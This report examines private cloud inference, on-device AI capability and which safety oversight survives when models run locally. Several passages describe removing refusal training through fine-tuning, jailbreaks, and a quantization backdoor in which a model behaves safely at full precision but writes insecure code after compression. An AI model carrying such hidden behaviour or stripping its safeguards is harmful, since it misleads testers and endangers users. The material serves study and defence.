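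Attestation shows which software is running, but that software can still be insecure. A researcher at the security firm Sentry found a serious flaw in PCC's published code, in the program that sets up a server as it starts. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, states that an attacker with privileged access to the network might have been able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the flaw and paid a reward of $150,000, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The researcher used the test version of PCC that Apple provides for finding such flaws. This is good evidence that publishing the software helps, because outsiders could not look for the same kind of flaw in an ordinary cloud service.

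Google's system has had less public scrutiny. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that Google hired, spent 100 person-days reviewing it. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the review found that the timing of traffic through the relay could, under certain conditions, reveal who sent a request. Google considered the risk low because so many people's requests pass through at once.

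NCC Group's review left out the AMD technology that isolates the servers' software, an important omission because a weakness in the chip can undermine everything that runs on it. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record vulnerabilities in 2026 in both Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent, which Google's and Apple's systems depend on. Chipmakers can often fix such flaws with new firmware, and sol pbc's app rejects processors with firmware below a minimum version.

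Smaller providers have done worse. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes break-ins at two of them, Phala and NEAR AI, that came to light in November 2026. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. NEAR AI's attested hardware worked correctly, but attackers exploited flaws in the software running on it. Volunteers had been reviewing NEAR AI's public code for months and had noticed part of the problem, but missed the steps the attackers used. Volunteers also missed a weakness in the encryption of another service, Venice, in four reviews, including one by Miller. Public code protects users only if skilled people have the time to read it, and Apple's large rewards give them a reason to do so.

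### What the operator can no longer monitor

An ordinary AI provider can store conversations, search them for signs of misuse and suspend the account responsible. Apple and Google designed their private clouds to make this impossible. They can't read the requests, they keep no record of them, and the credentials don't identify the sender. In this respect, such a cloud resembles a phone running its own model, although the company owns the hardware.

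The operator of a cloud model also has controls that it lacks over a downloaded model. It can replace the model for everyone at once, change which requests the model refuses, or switch a feature off. Google can also limit how many requests a device makes, because a separate server checks the device before issuing its anonymous credentials. That server could cut off a particular phone, but it has no information about what the owner asked.

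Automated checks can still run inside the protected server. NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute covered "AI Safety Modules", so Google evidently includes some checks of this kind. These checks can block a harmful request as it arrives, but without stored history they can't easily recognize someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

AI companies are looking for ways to keep more oversight than this. OpenAI began testing private inference with a few customers in November 2026. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that the wider business product includes automated safety reviews that let OpenAI's staff complete checks without seeing the content. Anthropic announced its version in September. It stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings from automated monitoring directly to the customer, so a business would have to act on misuse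 by its staff.

Apple or Google could also add software that reports suspicious requests. Under Apple's design, no iPhone would send data to the new software until its fingerprint appeared in the public log, and researchers could then find out what it reports.

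## How much AI runs on devices and how capable it is

Phones, PCs and cars run a huge number of small AI tasks, but data centers do nearly all of the arithmetic. Trade publications often predict that this will change. After the CES trade show in January 2026, PYMNTS's *Edge AI Is Gaining on the Cloud* forecast that most interactive AI would increasingly run locally. Whether this shift has begun depends on how AI use is measured.

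### Requests, tokens and arithmetic

Suppose a person makes 100 requests to language models in a day. A 3-billion-parameter model on the phone handles 90 of them, such as suggested replies, and each uses 200 tokens, including the prompt and reply. The other 10 go to a server model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. These requests average 5,000 tokens each because they involve long documents and reasoning. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter.

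| Measure | Phone | Server | Phone's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Tokens | 18,000 | 50,000 | 26% |
| Operations | 108 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 1% |

A phone maker could truthfully report that most AI requests stay on the device even if data centers did 99 percent of the computing. Counting camera effects and captions as requests would raise the phone's share further. Microsoft's figure of 2 trillion local inferences per month is this kind of count.

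Local AI use can grow without gaining a larger share of tokens if cloud use grows at least as fast. *Intelligence Per Watt* (Hazy Research, 2025) reports that the number of tokens Google Cloud processes per month had grown 1,300-fold by late 2025.

### Counts and forecasts

Deloitte expects inference to take up about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025, and expects almost all AI computing to happen in data centers or on companies' own servers. The forecast is based on 2025 data and gives no percentage for devices. Bits&Chips' *Machines that think from cloud to edge* says NPUs are "barely moving the aggregate needle", but it draws on Deloitte's forecast, so it adds little independent evidence.

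Mainelli and Ma (2026) similarly conclude in *Agents at the Edge*, a presentation for the market researcher IDC, that the first wave of AI devices "didn't shift much inference from the cloud". They say this was because operating system makers promised too much, software developers didn't adopt the NPU, the savings never arrived, and cloud AI remained far better. They don't estimate the share of inference that runs locally either.

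Deloitte puts 2025 sales of phones and PCs with AI accelerators in the hundreds of millions. ABI Research's *Edge AI Inference & Training Chipset Shipment by Architecture* (2026) covers other edge devices and forecasts that AI chip shipments will grow 17 percent a year to about 1.6 billion by 2031. That implies roughly 0.7 billion in 2026.

These figures show how many devices could run a model, but not how often they do. Download counts for programs such as llama.cpp have the same weakness, because someone who downloads a program may use it every day or never open it. Counts of requests to the models built into phones would be more useful, though a one-line reply and the summary of a long report would each count as one request.

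Most spending on AI chips also goes to data centers. Deloitte expects data centers to buy $250 billion to $300 billion of AI chips in 2026, and values the NPU in a phone or PC at a few dollars to tens of dollars. If 500 million new devices each contained a $10 NPU, the total would be $5 billion, or about 2 percent of the data-center figure. Deloitte puts the market for chips in robots, drones and self-driving vehicles at less than $5 billion.

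### A billion phones, measured in H100s

On paper, the world's phones have enormous computing power. Suppose that one billion of them each have a 40-TOPS NPU. NVIDIA's H100 data-center GPU has a peak of about 2,000 TOPS on dense 8-bit integers, so the phones would equal

1 billion × 40 / 2,000 = 20 million H100s

But nobody runs an NPU at full speed all day. If each phone did so for ten minutes a day, or 1/144 of the time, the total would fall to the equivalent of about 140,000 H100s running nonstop. One year's spending of $250 billion would buy about 8 million data-center chips at $30,000 each, the bottom of Deloitte's price range, so the phones would match less than 2 percent of that year's purchases.

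Even 140,000 H100s is too high an estimate for generating text, where memory limits the speed, though comparing peak bandwidth alone lowers it only slightly. A billion phones reading 60 GB per second each match about 18 million H100s reading 3,350 GB per second each. If each phone is used for ten minutes a day, that falls to about 125,000 H100s.

Batching makes a much bigger difference, because a server can use each weight it reads for dozens of people at once. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) found that cloud hardware delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule when it handled 64 requests at once instead of one. If the hardware's speed improved by the same factor, the billion phones would match only about 6,000 to 11,000 H100s at generating text.

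The estimate is also generous in assuming that every phone has a recent NPU, that software keeps it busy and that the phone doesn't overheat. But the total leaves out PCs, cars and the phones' CPUs and GPUs. A million cars with 500-TOPS computers, each driven for an hour a day, would add the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s at peak rates.

Even if phones' combined computing power equals a data center's, that doesn't mean they could replace it. Each phone has to fit the whole model in its own memory, so a billion phones can't run a model that is too large for each of them.

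### How many requests a local model could answer

The case for local AI looks stronger when one considers how many requests don't need a frontier model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token on about a million standalone questions. Roughly half were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. On the ChatGPT prompts, they counted a local model as successful if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model.

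| Local model | Requests answered successfully |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% |
| Best of all the local models for each question | 89% |

The last figure is the paper's headline result, but no real product could count on reaching it, because the device would have to store all the models and know in advance which one would answer correctly. Choosing from more than 20 models also raises the chance that one of them is right by luck. On one set of reasoning problems, local models scored 88.3 percent by this method and cloud models only 82.9 percent, because the method had just three cloud models to choose from.

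GPT-OSS-120B needs a computer with about 128 GB of memory. The relevant figure for a phone is between 50 and 58 percent.

The success rate of the best local model rose from 23 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2025. Some of that gain comes from bigger computers. The 2023 model fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, while the 2025 model needs a high-end Mac.

All these percentages describe how much could run locally, which may be far more than actually does. The main results are also for single questions, while an agent may have to get dozens of steps right in a row.

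### How far local models trail the frontier

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is far too large for a phone or laptop. *키미 K3.1 프로* (송, 2026) lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, it would need 1.4 TB, more than 100 times the memory of an iPhone 18 Pro.

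The testing company Artificial Analysis scores small models on the same scale, its Progress Index. The next table uses its late-2026 scores from *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* and *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, with Raschka's figures for the two largest models. The table assumes 4-bit weights and the memory limits worked out earlier.

| Hardware | A leading model that fits | Score |
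|---|---|---|
| Phone with 8 GB | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 242 |
| Phone with 12 GB | K2 Horizon 7B | 256 |
| Laptop with 16 GB | MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 264 |
| Gaming GPU with 32 GB | Qwen4 35B A3B | 300 |
| Servers, open weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 |
| Servers, closed | Claude Fable 5.2 | 368 |

Going by Raschka's dates, the best model for a gaming GPU is at least about six months behind closed models. Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 points 177 days before December 3, so closed models must have passed 300 by then.

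Phones are further behind. The 7-billion-parameter model scores 256 points, close to the 253 of Google's Gemma 4 31B. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 set to low reasoning. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so a flagship phone can run a model roughly as capable as a 16-month-old frontier model on a low setting. This comparison is rough because the April result used a different index. The phone's model may also lose some accuracy when compressed to fit the device.

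The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that run on a single top gaming GPU matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. As of late November 2026, this was still the newest estimate for consumer hardware on Epoch's *Open-weight models* page. Epoch's newer estimates cover open models of any size. It put them four months behind the frontier in May 2026, and 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity in October.

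According to the investor Tunguz, it took 23 months for a phone-size model to match GPT-4o. That figure comes from one old coding benchmark, HumanEval, so it's weak evidence of how phone models compare with larger ones in general.

Benchmarks probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

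The gap also depends on the task. In April, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at medium effort on Artificial Analysis's agent tests, 55 to 46. On a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, it scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Small models have fewer weights in which to store facts. Thinking for longer doesn't supply the missing facts, but a search tool could if the device is online.

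Local models are already good enough for some users. In *Running local models is good now*, the engineer Boykis (2026) describes coding with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on a 2022 Mac with 64 GB of memory. The model reorganized a script into several modules and wrote tests. Boykis put its accuracy and speed at about 75 percent of those of frontier models, but this is one person's impression, and the Mac has four times the memory of a basic Copilot+ PC.

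### Will the local share grow?

The share of AI requests handled on devices will probably grow because small models can handle more of them each year, but devices' share of total AI computation is more likely to stay tiny.

Agents are the best reason to expect on-device AI to grow. Mainelli and Ma argue that a device already has the sensors, permissions and personal history an agent needs, and that running steps locally lowers the cost of each step. They expect devices to coordinate the work and send the hardest parts to the cloud.

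Based on the earlier OnePlus 15 measurements, an agent step with 4,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens takes about 27 joules and 3.6 seconds on the phone with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, if the NPU processes the input and the CPU generates the output. A 100-step task would use about 4 percent of the battery and take six minutes, long enough for the phone to get hot. The app's maker would pay nothing for those steps. Privacy is another reason to run them locally, since an agent may read every message on the screen.

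Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily give devices an advantage, though. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million requests, divided between four small models on Macs and one large model on a server. With software that chose the right model 80 percent of the time, the system used 64 percent less energy and cost 59 percent less than the large model alone. Most of the savings came from using smaller models. A cloud company could run the same small models in batches and might save even more. Even without batching, NVIDIA's B200 server GPU delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as a Mac's M4 Max.

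Deloitte cites an estimate that long reasoning takes more than 100 times as much computing as summarizing an email. If it took 100 times as much, a phone handling 99 simple requests would do about as much computing as a server handling one long reasoning request. If the server's model were also 30 times as large, the phone's share of the total would fall from about half to about 3 percent.

People are willing to pay for the best models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) credits coding and agent work with raising Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. As long as frontier models keep improving, people may still send their most demanding work to the cloud, even when a local model matches last year's best.

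The memory shortage makes it expensive to close the gap with better hardware. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) compares PCs built for local AI, the best of which have 128 GB of memory, with AI subscriptions that cost $20 to $200 a month. The $2,599 starting price of Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra would pay for almost 11 years of the cheapest subscription, or 13 months of the most expensive. Buying such a machine to save money makes sense mainly for heavy users who can accept a weaker model.

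## Which kinds of oversight depend on the cloud

When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can refuse a request, keep a copy of it or stop serving the person who sent it. On a device, the amount of oversight that survives depends on who controls the software around the model. There are three common cases:

- A built-in model comes with the operating system. Apple or Google controls both the model and the service that apps use to reach it.
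- An app can include its own open-weight model. The app's developer chooses the model and writes the code around it.
- A user can download an open-weight model and run it directly with a program such as llama.cpp. No company has to be involved after the download.

### What a cloud provider can do

The table lists eight things a cloud provider can do and shows whether anyone could still do them on a device. It covers what is technically possible, which is often more than companies choose to do.

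| Function | What it requires | Built-in model | Open-weight model in an app | Open-weight model the user runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify customers | an identity check before access | partly, through the device or account | only if the app requires a login | no |
| Log use | copies of requests on the company's machines | possible, but gives up the privacy of local processing | possible, with the same drawback | no |
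| Screen requests | a filter the user can't bypass | yes | yes, within that app | only if the user installs one |
| Limit rates | a counter the user can't reset | yes | yes, within that app | no |
| Suspend accounts | a model that won't run without permission | possible | if the app has accounts | no |
| Patch or withdraw a model | control over every copy | yes, once devices update | within that app, once it updates | no |
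| Report incidents | someone who can see them | only what devices send back | only what the app sends back | only if the user or a victim reports them |
| Answer a court order | stored records | little beyond what is on the device | the app's records, if any | only what is on the device |

Controls inside an app provide limited oversight because a user who dislikes the app's filter can download the same model weights and run them outside the app.

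Verifying customers is hard even in the cloud. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, but its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that got around the block with VPNs. Open-weight developers could check people before they download a model, but Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access. Anyone who passed the check could also give the model to others.

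Logs let a provider recognize misuse that spans many requests. Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable model for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. A model running on a laptop gives the provider no such logs. VentureBeat's *Your developers are already running AI locally* points out that workplace tools for monitoring data leaving the network don't detect local use. But an app with a local model may still record prompts or contact a server, and *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) warns that it can be technically complex to tell whether a system is truly local.

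Screening can happen inside the model, which its developer trains to refuse some requests, or in a separate filter. Users who have the weights can undo this training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training, removes controls inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can remain. Apple's and Google's filters therefore still apply even if someone gets around the built-in model's training. Someone who runs the weights directly controls both the model and any filter. Researchers are developing safety checks for small models, such as *SAFESHIELD* (2026), but these help only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them.

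Oversight of cloud and on-device models differs most clearly when a model has to be withdrawn. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day (Anthropic, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). No such order could work for published weights because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses, nobody can recall a model after its release.

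Providers need records to report incidents and answer court orders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how its investigators review suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts. The company also publishes half-yearly reports on government requests for user data. With a local model, the police would need the device itself, and the program may not have saved the conversation. Operators of private clouds such as Apple's also lack much of this information by design.

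People can also run open-weight models on rented cloud hardware. The cloud provider may not see the prompts, but it knows who is paying and how much computing they use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines how providers could verify customers' identities, work out what kind of job they are running and track their computing use. These checks don't cover a model on the user's own laptop either.

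### Why governance through computing power misses small devices

Some researchers and governments want to oversee AI through the hardware it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why this could work. Large AI projects are detectable, because they often need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold physical chips more easily than anyone can restrict data or algorithms. Officials can measure computing power, and only a few companies can make the chips.

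Inference on a phone has almost none of these properties. It uses one chip and less than 10 watts, so nobody outside could distinguish it from ordinary use. Sellers can't reserve the chip for approved AI users, because the same chip runs the camera and the messaging apps. The operations can in principle be counted, but only by software on the phone. The supply chain is still concentrated, with a few companies designing and making most phone chips, but billions of people buy the finished devices.

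The literature acknowledges this limit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* claims only that large-scale training and deployment are detectable, and *Governing Through the Cloud* restricts its proposals to frontier AI. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could track heavy use of closed models, because those models run in the cloud. It adds that this might fail if dangerous uses don't need extraordinary amounts of computing, since they would then look like safe ones.

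Existing rules also count the operations used to train a model, so they don't measure its use on devices. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari compared three such regimes, in the EU, the United States and the UK, and found that none attaches any duty to inference. Counting inference would hardly help with phones, because a 40-TOPS NPU running continuously at full speed would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^25 operations.

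A much lower computing threshold would catch legitimate users before it caught malicious ones. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated the computing needed for several kinds of online fraud and manipulation, and for ordinary work such as predicting protein structures and filtering spam. Every ordinary task needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. One biomedical experiment used enough to generate hundreds of millions of fake posts or images.

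*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises the further problem that a model below the training threshold may match one above it by doing far more computing for each answer. This is mainly a concern for servers. A phone can generate several answers and choose the best, as Hao and colleagues showed, but a thousandfold increase in computing would take far too long and overheat the phone.

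Rules based on computing power can still apply to the developer, because even small models usually come from companies that train them in data centers. But those rules apply before release and do not affect how people use the model afterwards.

### Documented misuse of local models

The best-documented misuse is creating child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025. They found 3,443 videos, compared with 13 the year before. Offenders can run the AI tools offline on ordinary computers and share them privately, which makes detection and enforcement "exceptionally difficult".

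These counts don't show how much of the material came from local models. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* also cautions that the totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It does say that open-source video models became significantly more available in 2025.

Political manipulation is the other well-documented use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who uploaded reports on covert operations against critics of the government. The operations used at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. At that scale, "locally deployed" may well mean on the organization's own servers rather than on laptops. The case is good evidence that people use open-weight models to avoid depending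 on a foreign provider, but weak evidence about consumer devices.

None of these reports identifies a phone's NPU as the hardware used. But misuse on a phone would be hard to find. OpenAI learned about the Chinese operation only because someone involved also used ChatGPT. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to the total.

### The argument for concern

The argument that local inference weakens safety has three premises:

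1. Models that fit on people's devices can help them do serious harm.
2. Monitoring by cloud providers prevents much of that harm.
3. Nothing else would prevent it if the model ran locally.

If all three are true, capable local models make the world less safe. Most people never try to misuse a model, so the risk depends less on how much AI use moves onto devices than on whether the few who do try can get a capable model that nobody oversees. A billion more phones with a filtered, built-in model would add less risk than one much better open-weight model.

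### How much harm a small model can do

Puri offers the most direct support for the first premise. The study identified the text, images and audio that past campaigns needed, including phishing, voice-cloning fraud and political bots. It then estimated the computation that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would use to produce them. A single Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could meet most of these estimates. One campaign consisted of 50,000 to 100,000 posts about Brexit. At 50 tokens per post, 100,000 posts come to 5 million tokens, which an iPhone 18 Pro could generate in a little over two days at its ceiling of 26 tokens per second, if it didn't overheat.

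The posts might not work, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that extra training made an open model with 8 billion parameters more persuasive, but that larger models tend to persuade better.

Small models are less useful for complicated attacks. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) says that compact local models lower barriers to misuse but are brittle on some topics. Small errors also add up over a long task. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were only four to five months behind closed ones on narrow hacking tasks, but such models generally need servers.

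Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. If a million tokens cost a dollar, $1,000 would buy a billion tokens. A phone would need more than a year to generate that many, even with a much smaller model.

The first premise is currently convincing for abusive images, fraud and propaganda, but much less so for advanced hacking. This could change quickly. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open-weight model that fits on a 128 GB MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 points on an Artificial Analysis index between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's memory did not increase.

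### How much harm cloud monitoring prevents

Providers do find misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, which were only some of its bans. Ansari rates 15 of 20 methods for overseeing inference as using technology that a major provider already runs. The ratings are partly subjective, though a second rater who checked seven agreed exactly on five.

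A ban doesn't prove that the provider prevented any harm, and it often comes late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a victim's stolen API key, a password that lets software call a cloud model, for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Another group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic disrupted both groups only after they had done serious damage.

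A ban prevents only the harm that someone could do with the cloud model but not with the next best tool. In the Chinese case, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes another group that used ChatGPT to refine phishing software it wanted to run on DeepSeek.

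But people don't always switch to open-weight models. The two Chinese networks in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT even though good Chinese open-weight models were available. OpenAI couldn't determine why, but the networks presumably found ChatGPT better or more convenient, so losing access probably hindered them somewhat.

Monitoring is most valuable for the strongest models, which have no good local substitute. In 2025 OpenAI still saw attackers using AI mainly to do familiar things faster. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that individuals could use its cloud models to run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The first two premises therefore apply best to different harms. Banning a propagandist from the cloud achieves little because small local models can already produce propaganda. Monitoring can do more to stop advanced hacking, but most models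 capable of it don't fit on a device. The argument will become stronger if local models become capable of advanced hacking.

### What remains without monitoring

The third premise is too strong, because many harmful projects succeed only if their output leaves the device. A fake post needs a social network, and a fraudulent email has to get past a spam filter. In the Takaichi campaign, the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, which they could do without knowing which model had produced the posts. The videos that OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had at most four views each.

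This protection doesn't cover every harm. An abusive image can cause harm even if it only circulates privately. Puri notes that defenders may keep up with spam and hacking tools, but that designing a pathogen could be much easier than making and distributing a vaccine. An attacker would still need a laboratory and materials, which other people can control. Laws and technical safeguards can also apply to some local use.

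Cloud monitoring can also protect users at risk of harming themselves. Anthropic, for example, has a protocol for conversations in which someone expresses suicidal thoughts. A developer can also train a local model to respond carefully, but won't notice if it fails.

### What monitoring costs everyone else

Cloud monitoring covers mostly innocent people. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day and one in a million is seriously harmful. A filter that catches 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would flag 990 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones each day. Employees who reviewed every flagged request would read about a thousand harmless ones for each harmful one.

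Stored conversations are also useful to governments, which may be looking for dissidents rather than criminals. One Chinese user in OpenAI's June report asked ChatGPT to design a system to track what "key persons" wrote online. A person being tracked this way has good reason to prefer a model that keeps no records off the device, as does a doctor with patient files or a company with trade secrets. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is a greater threat to privacy than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is underdeveloped.

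Central control can also deny models to the people it is meant to protect. The June 2026 order cut off all Fable 5 users because of a suspected jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that only a few hundred approved organizations can use the American models best suited to cyber defense, and nobody can predict who will be attacked next. It argues that open models may be the only realistic option for most other organizations, though a model strong enough for cyber defense will often have to run on an organization's own server rather than a laptop.

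## Controls that can still reach AI on devices

A developer can't switch off an open-weight model on someone else's laptop, but it can decide what the model learns and whether to publish it. Other companies control the laptop's operating system and chips, and governments can regulate its owner. These controls differ mainly in whether they still work once someone has the weights.

### Before release

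Developers can correct a mistake in a cloud model but not in downloaded copies of an open-weight one, so testing before release matters more for open weights. In 2026, however, the Trump administration exempted American companies' open-weight models from its safety review of new frontier models, according to reports cited in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). The exemption makes it easier for American developers to compete with Chinese ones. The review is officially voluntary, though the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the government's steps since April amount to a licensing system.

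A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, announced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on October 23, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by November 4. If testers had found a serious problem in those 12 days, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private.

Licenses give developers some control over a model after its release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Companies with lawyers will probably comply with these terms, but criminals who have downloaded the model have no reason to.

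### Removing dangerous material from training

Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from its reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model learns by trial and error. The model scored 81 percent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while an unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the previous model's score as 33 percent. The filtered model therefore kept 48 of the 57.5 points that the unfiltered version gained over the previous model.

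Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. This standard is weak because the limit rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model.

Filtering training data may work better for specialized knowledge than for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. At 4 bits per weight plus scaling factors, a model this size takes up about 3.9 GB and fits on a phone with 12 GB of memory. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, and the filtering caused no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone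 put in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection if the model can search the web.

### Safety training after fine-tuning and compression

Most developers rely on safety training instead. This teaches a model to refuse certain requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in its weights, so a user only has to remove the refusal behavior to get an answer.

Weakening a model's refusals through fine-tuning takes little work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from under 1 percent to about 80 percent. Fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions raised the share to about 16 percent. An app developer who adapts an open-weight model to write recipes could therefore weaken its refusals by accident.

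Larger models cost only a little more to alter. The report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee puts the computing cost at a few thousand dollars for the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified that model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work to date.

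Moderate compression does less damage. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models on measures such as toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models with 4-bit weights behaved about as well as the originals, but reducing the weights to 3 bits or removing half of them did significant damage. Phone models now go down to 2 bits or even 1, below anything in that comparison, so a developer can't assume that these models' refusals survive. Apple's method of training with rounded weights could help, since the training can include examples of requests the model should refuse.

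An attacker can also train a model to misbehave only after it is compressed. In the earlier hand-worked example, every weight between 0.15 and 0.45 rounds to 0.30, so many full-precision models produce the same compressed one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues used this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They trained a model to misbehave and calculated how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. Then they retrained the model to behave well while keeping the weights within those ranges. The 16-bit version looked harmless in tests, but the bad behavior returned when a user compressed it. One of their models wrote insecure code only after compression. Testers therefore need to check the compressed file that people will run, as well as the original.

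### What the operating system and app stores control

Apple and Google have the most control over the models built into their phones. Apple's Foundation Models framework filters both the prompt and the reply. A software update can change the filter and the model together, and most owners have little reason to refuse it.

App stores also have some control over apps that bring their own models. Google Play, for example, requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output from within the app. Google or Apple can remove an app that breaks the rules. This works best against "nudify" apps and similar products, which need to advertise what they do to find customers.

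App store review works less well against general-purpose apps that let users download their own models. The reviewer sees a chat program with no model, and the user adds the weights later. A store could require such apps to block certain model files, but any edit to a file, even a small round of fine-tuning, changes its fingerprint. On Windows, Macs and Linux, people can also install programs without using a store.

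Chipmakers such as Qualcomm and Apple could also, in principle, use their closed NPU compilers to block certain models from running on the NPU. But users could still run those models on the CPU or GPU with llama.cpp, often with no loss of speed when generating text.

### Checks that run on the device

The phone itself could also check prompts and outputs for illegal material. Privacy advocates object much more strongly if the phone reports what it finds.

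Apple's Communication Safety feature looks for nudity in images that a child sends or receives, blurs them and shows a warning. The check runs on the phone and Apple doesn't learn the result. In August 2021 Apple proposed something different for photos on their way to its iCloud storage service:

1. The phone would use a neural network to calculate a short fingerprint of each photo. Similar-looking photos would get the same fingerprint.
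2. It would compare the fingerprint with a list of known child abuse images and attach an encrypted result to the upload.
3. After about 30 matches, Apple would be able to decrypt the results for those photos. An employee would look at low-resolution copies and report confirmed cases.

Within weeks, people extracted the fingerprinting network from Apple's software and made harmless pictures with matching fingerprints. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in 2022.

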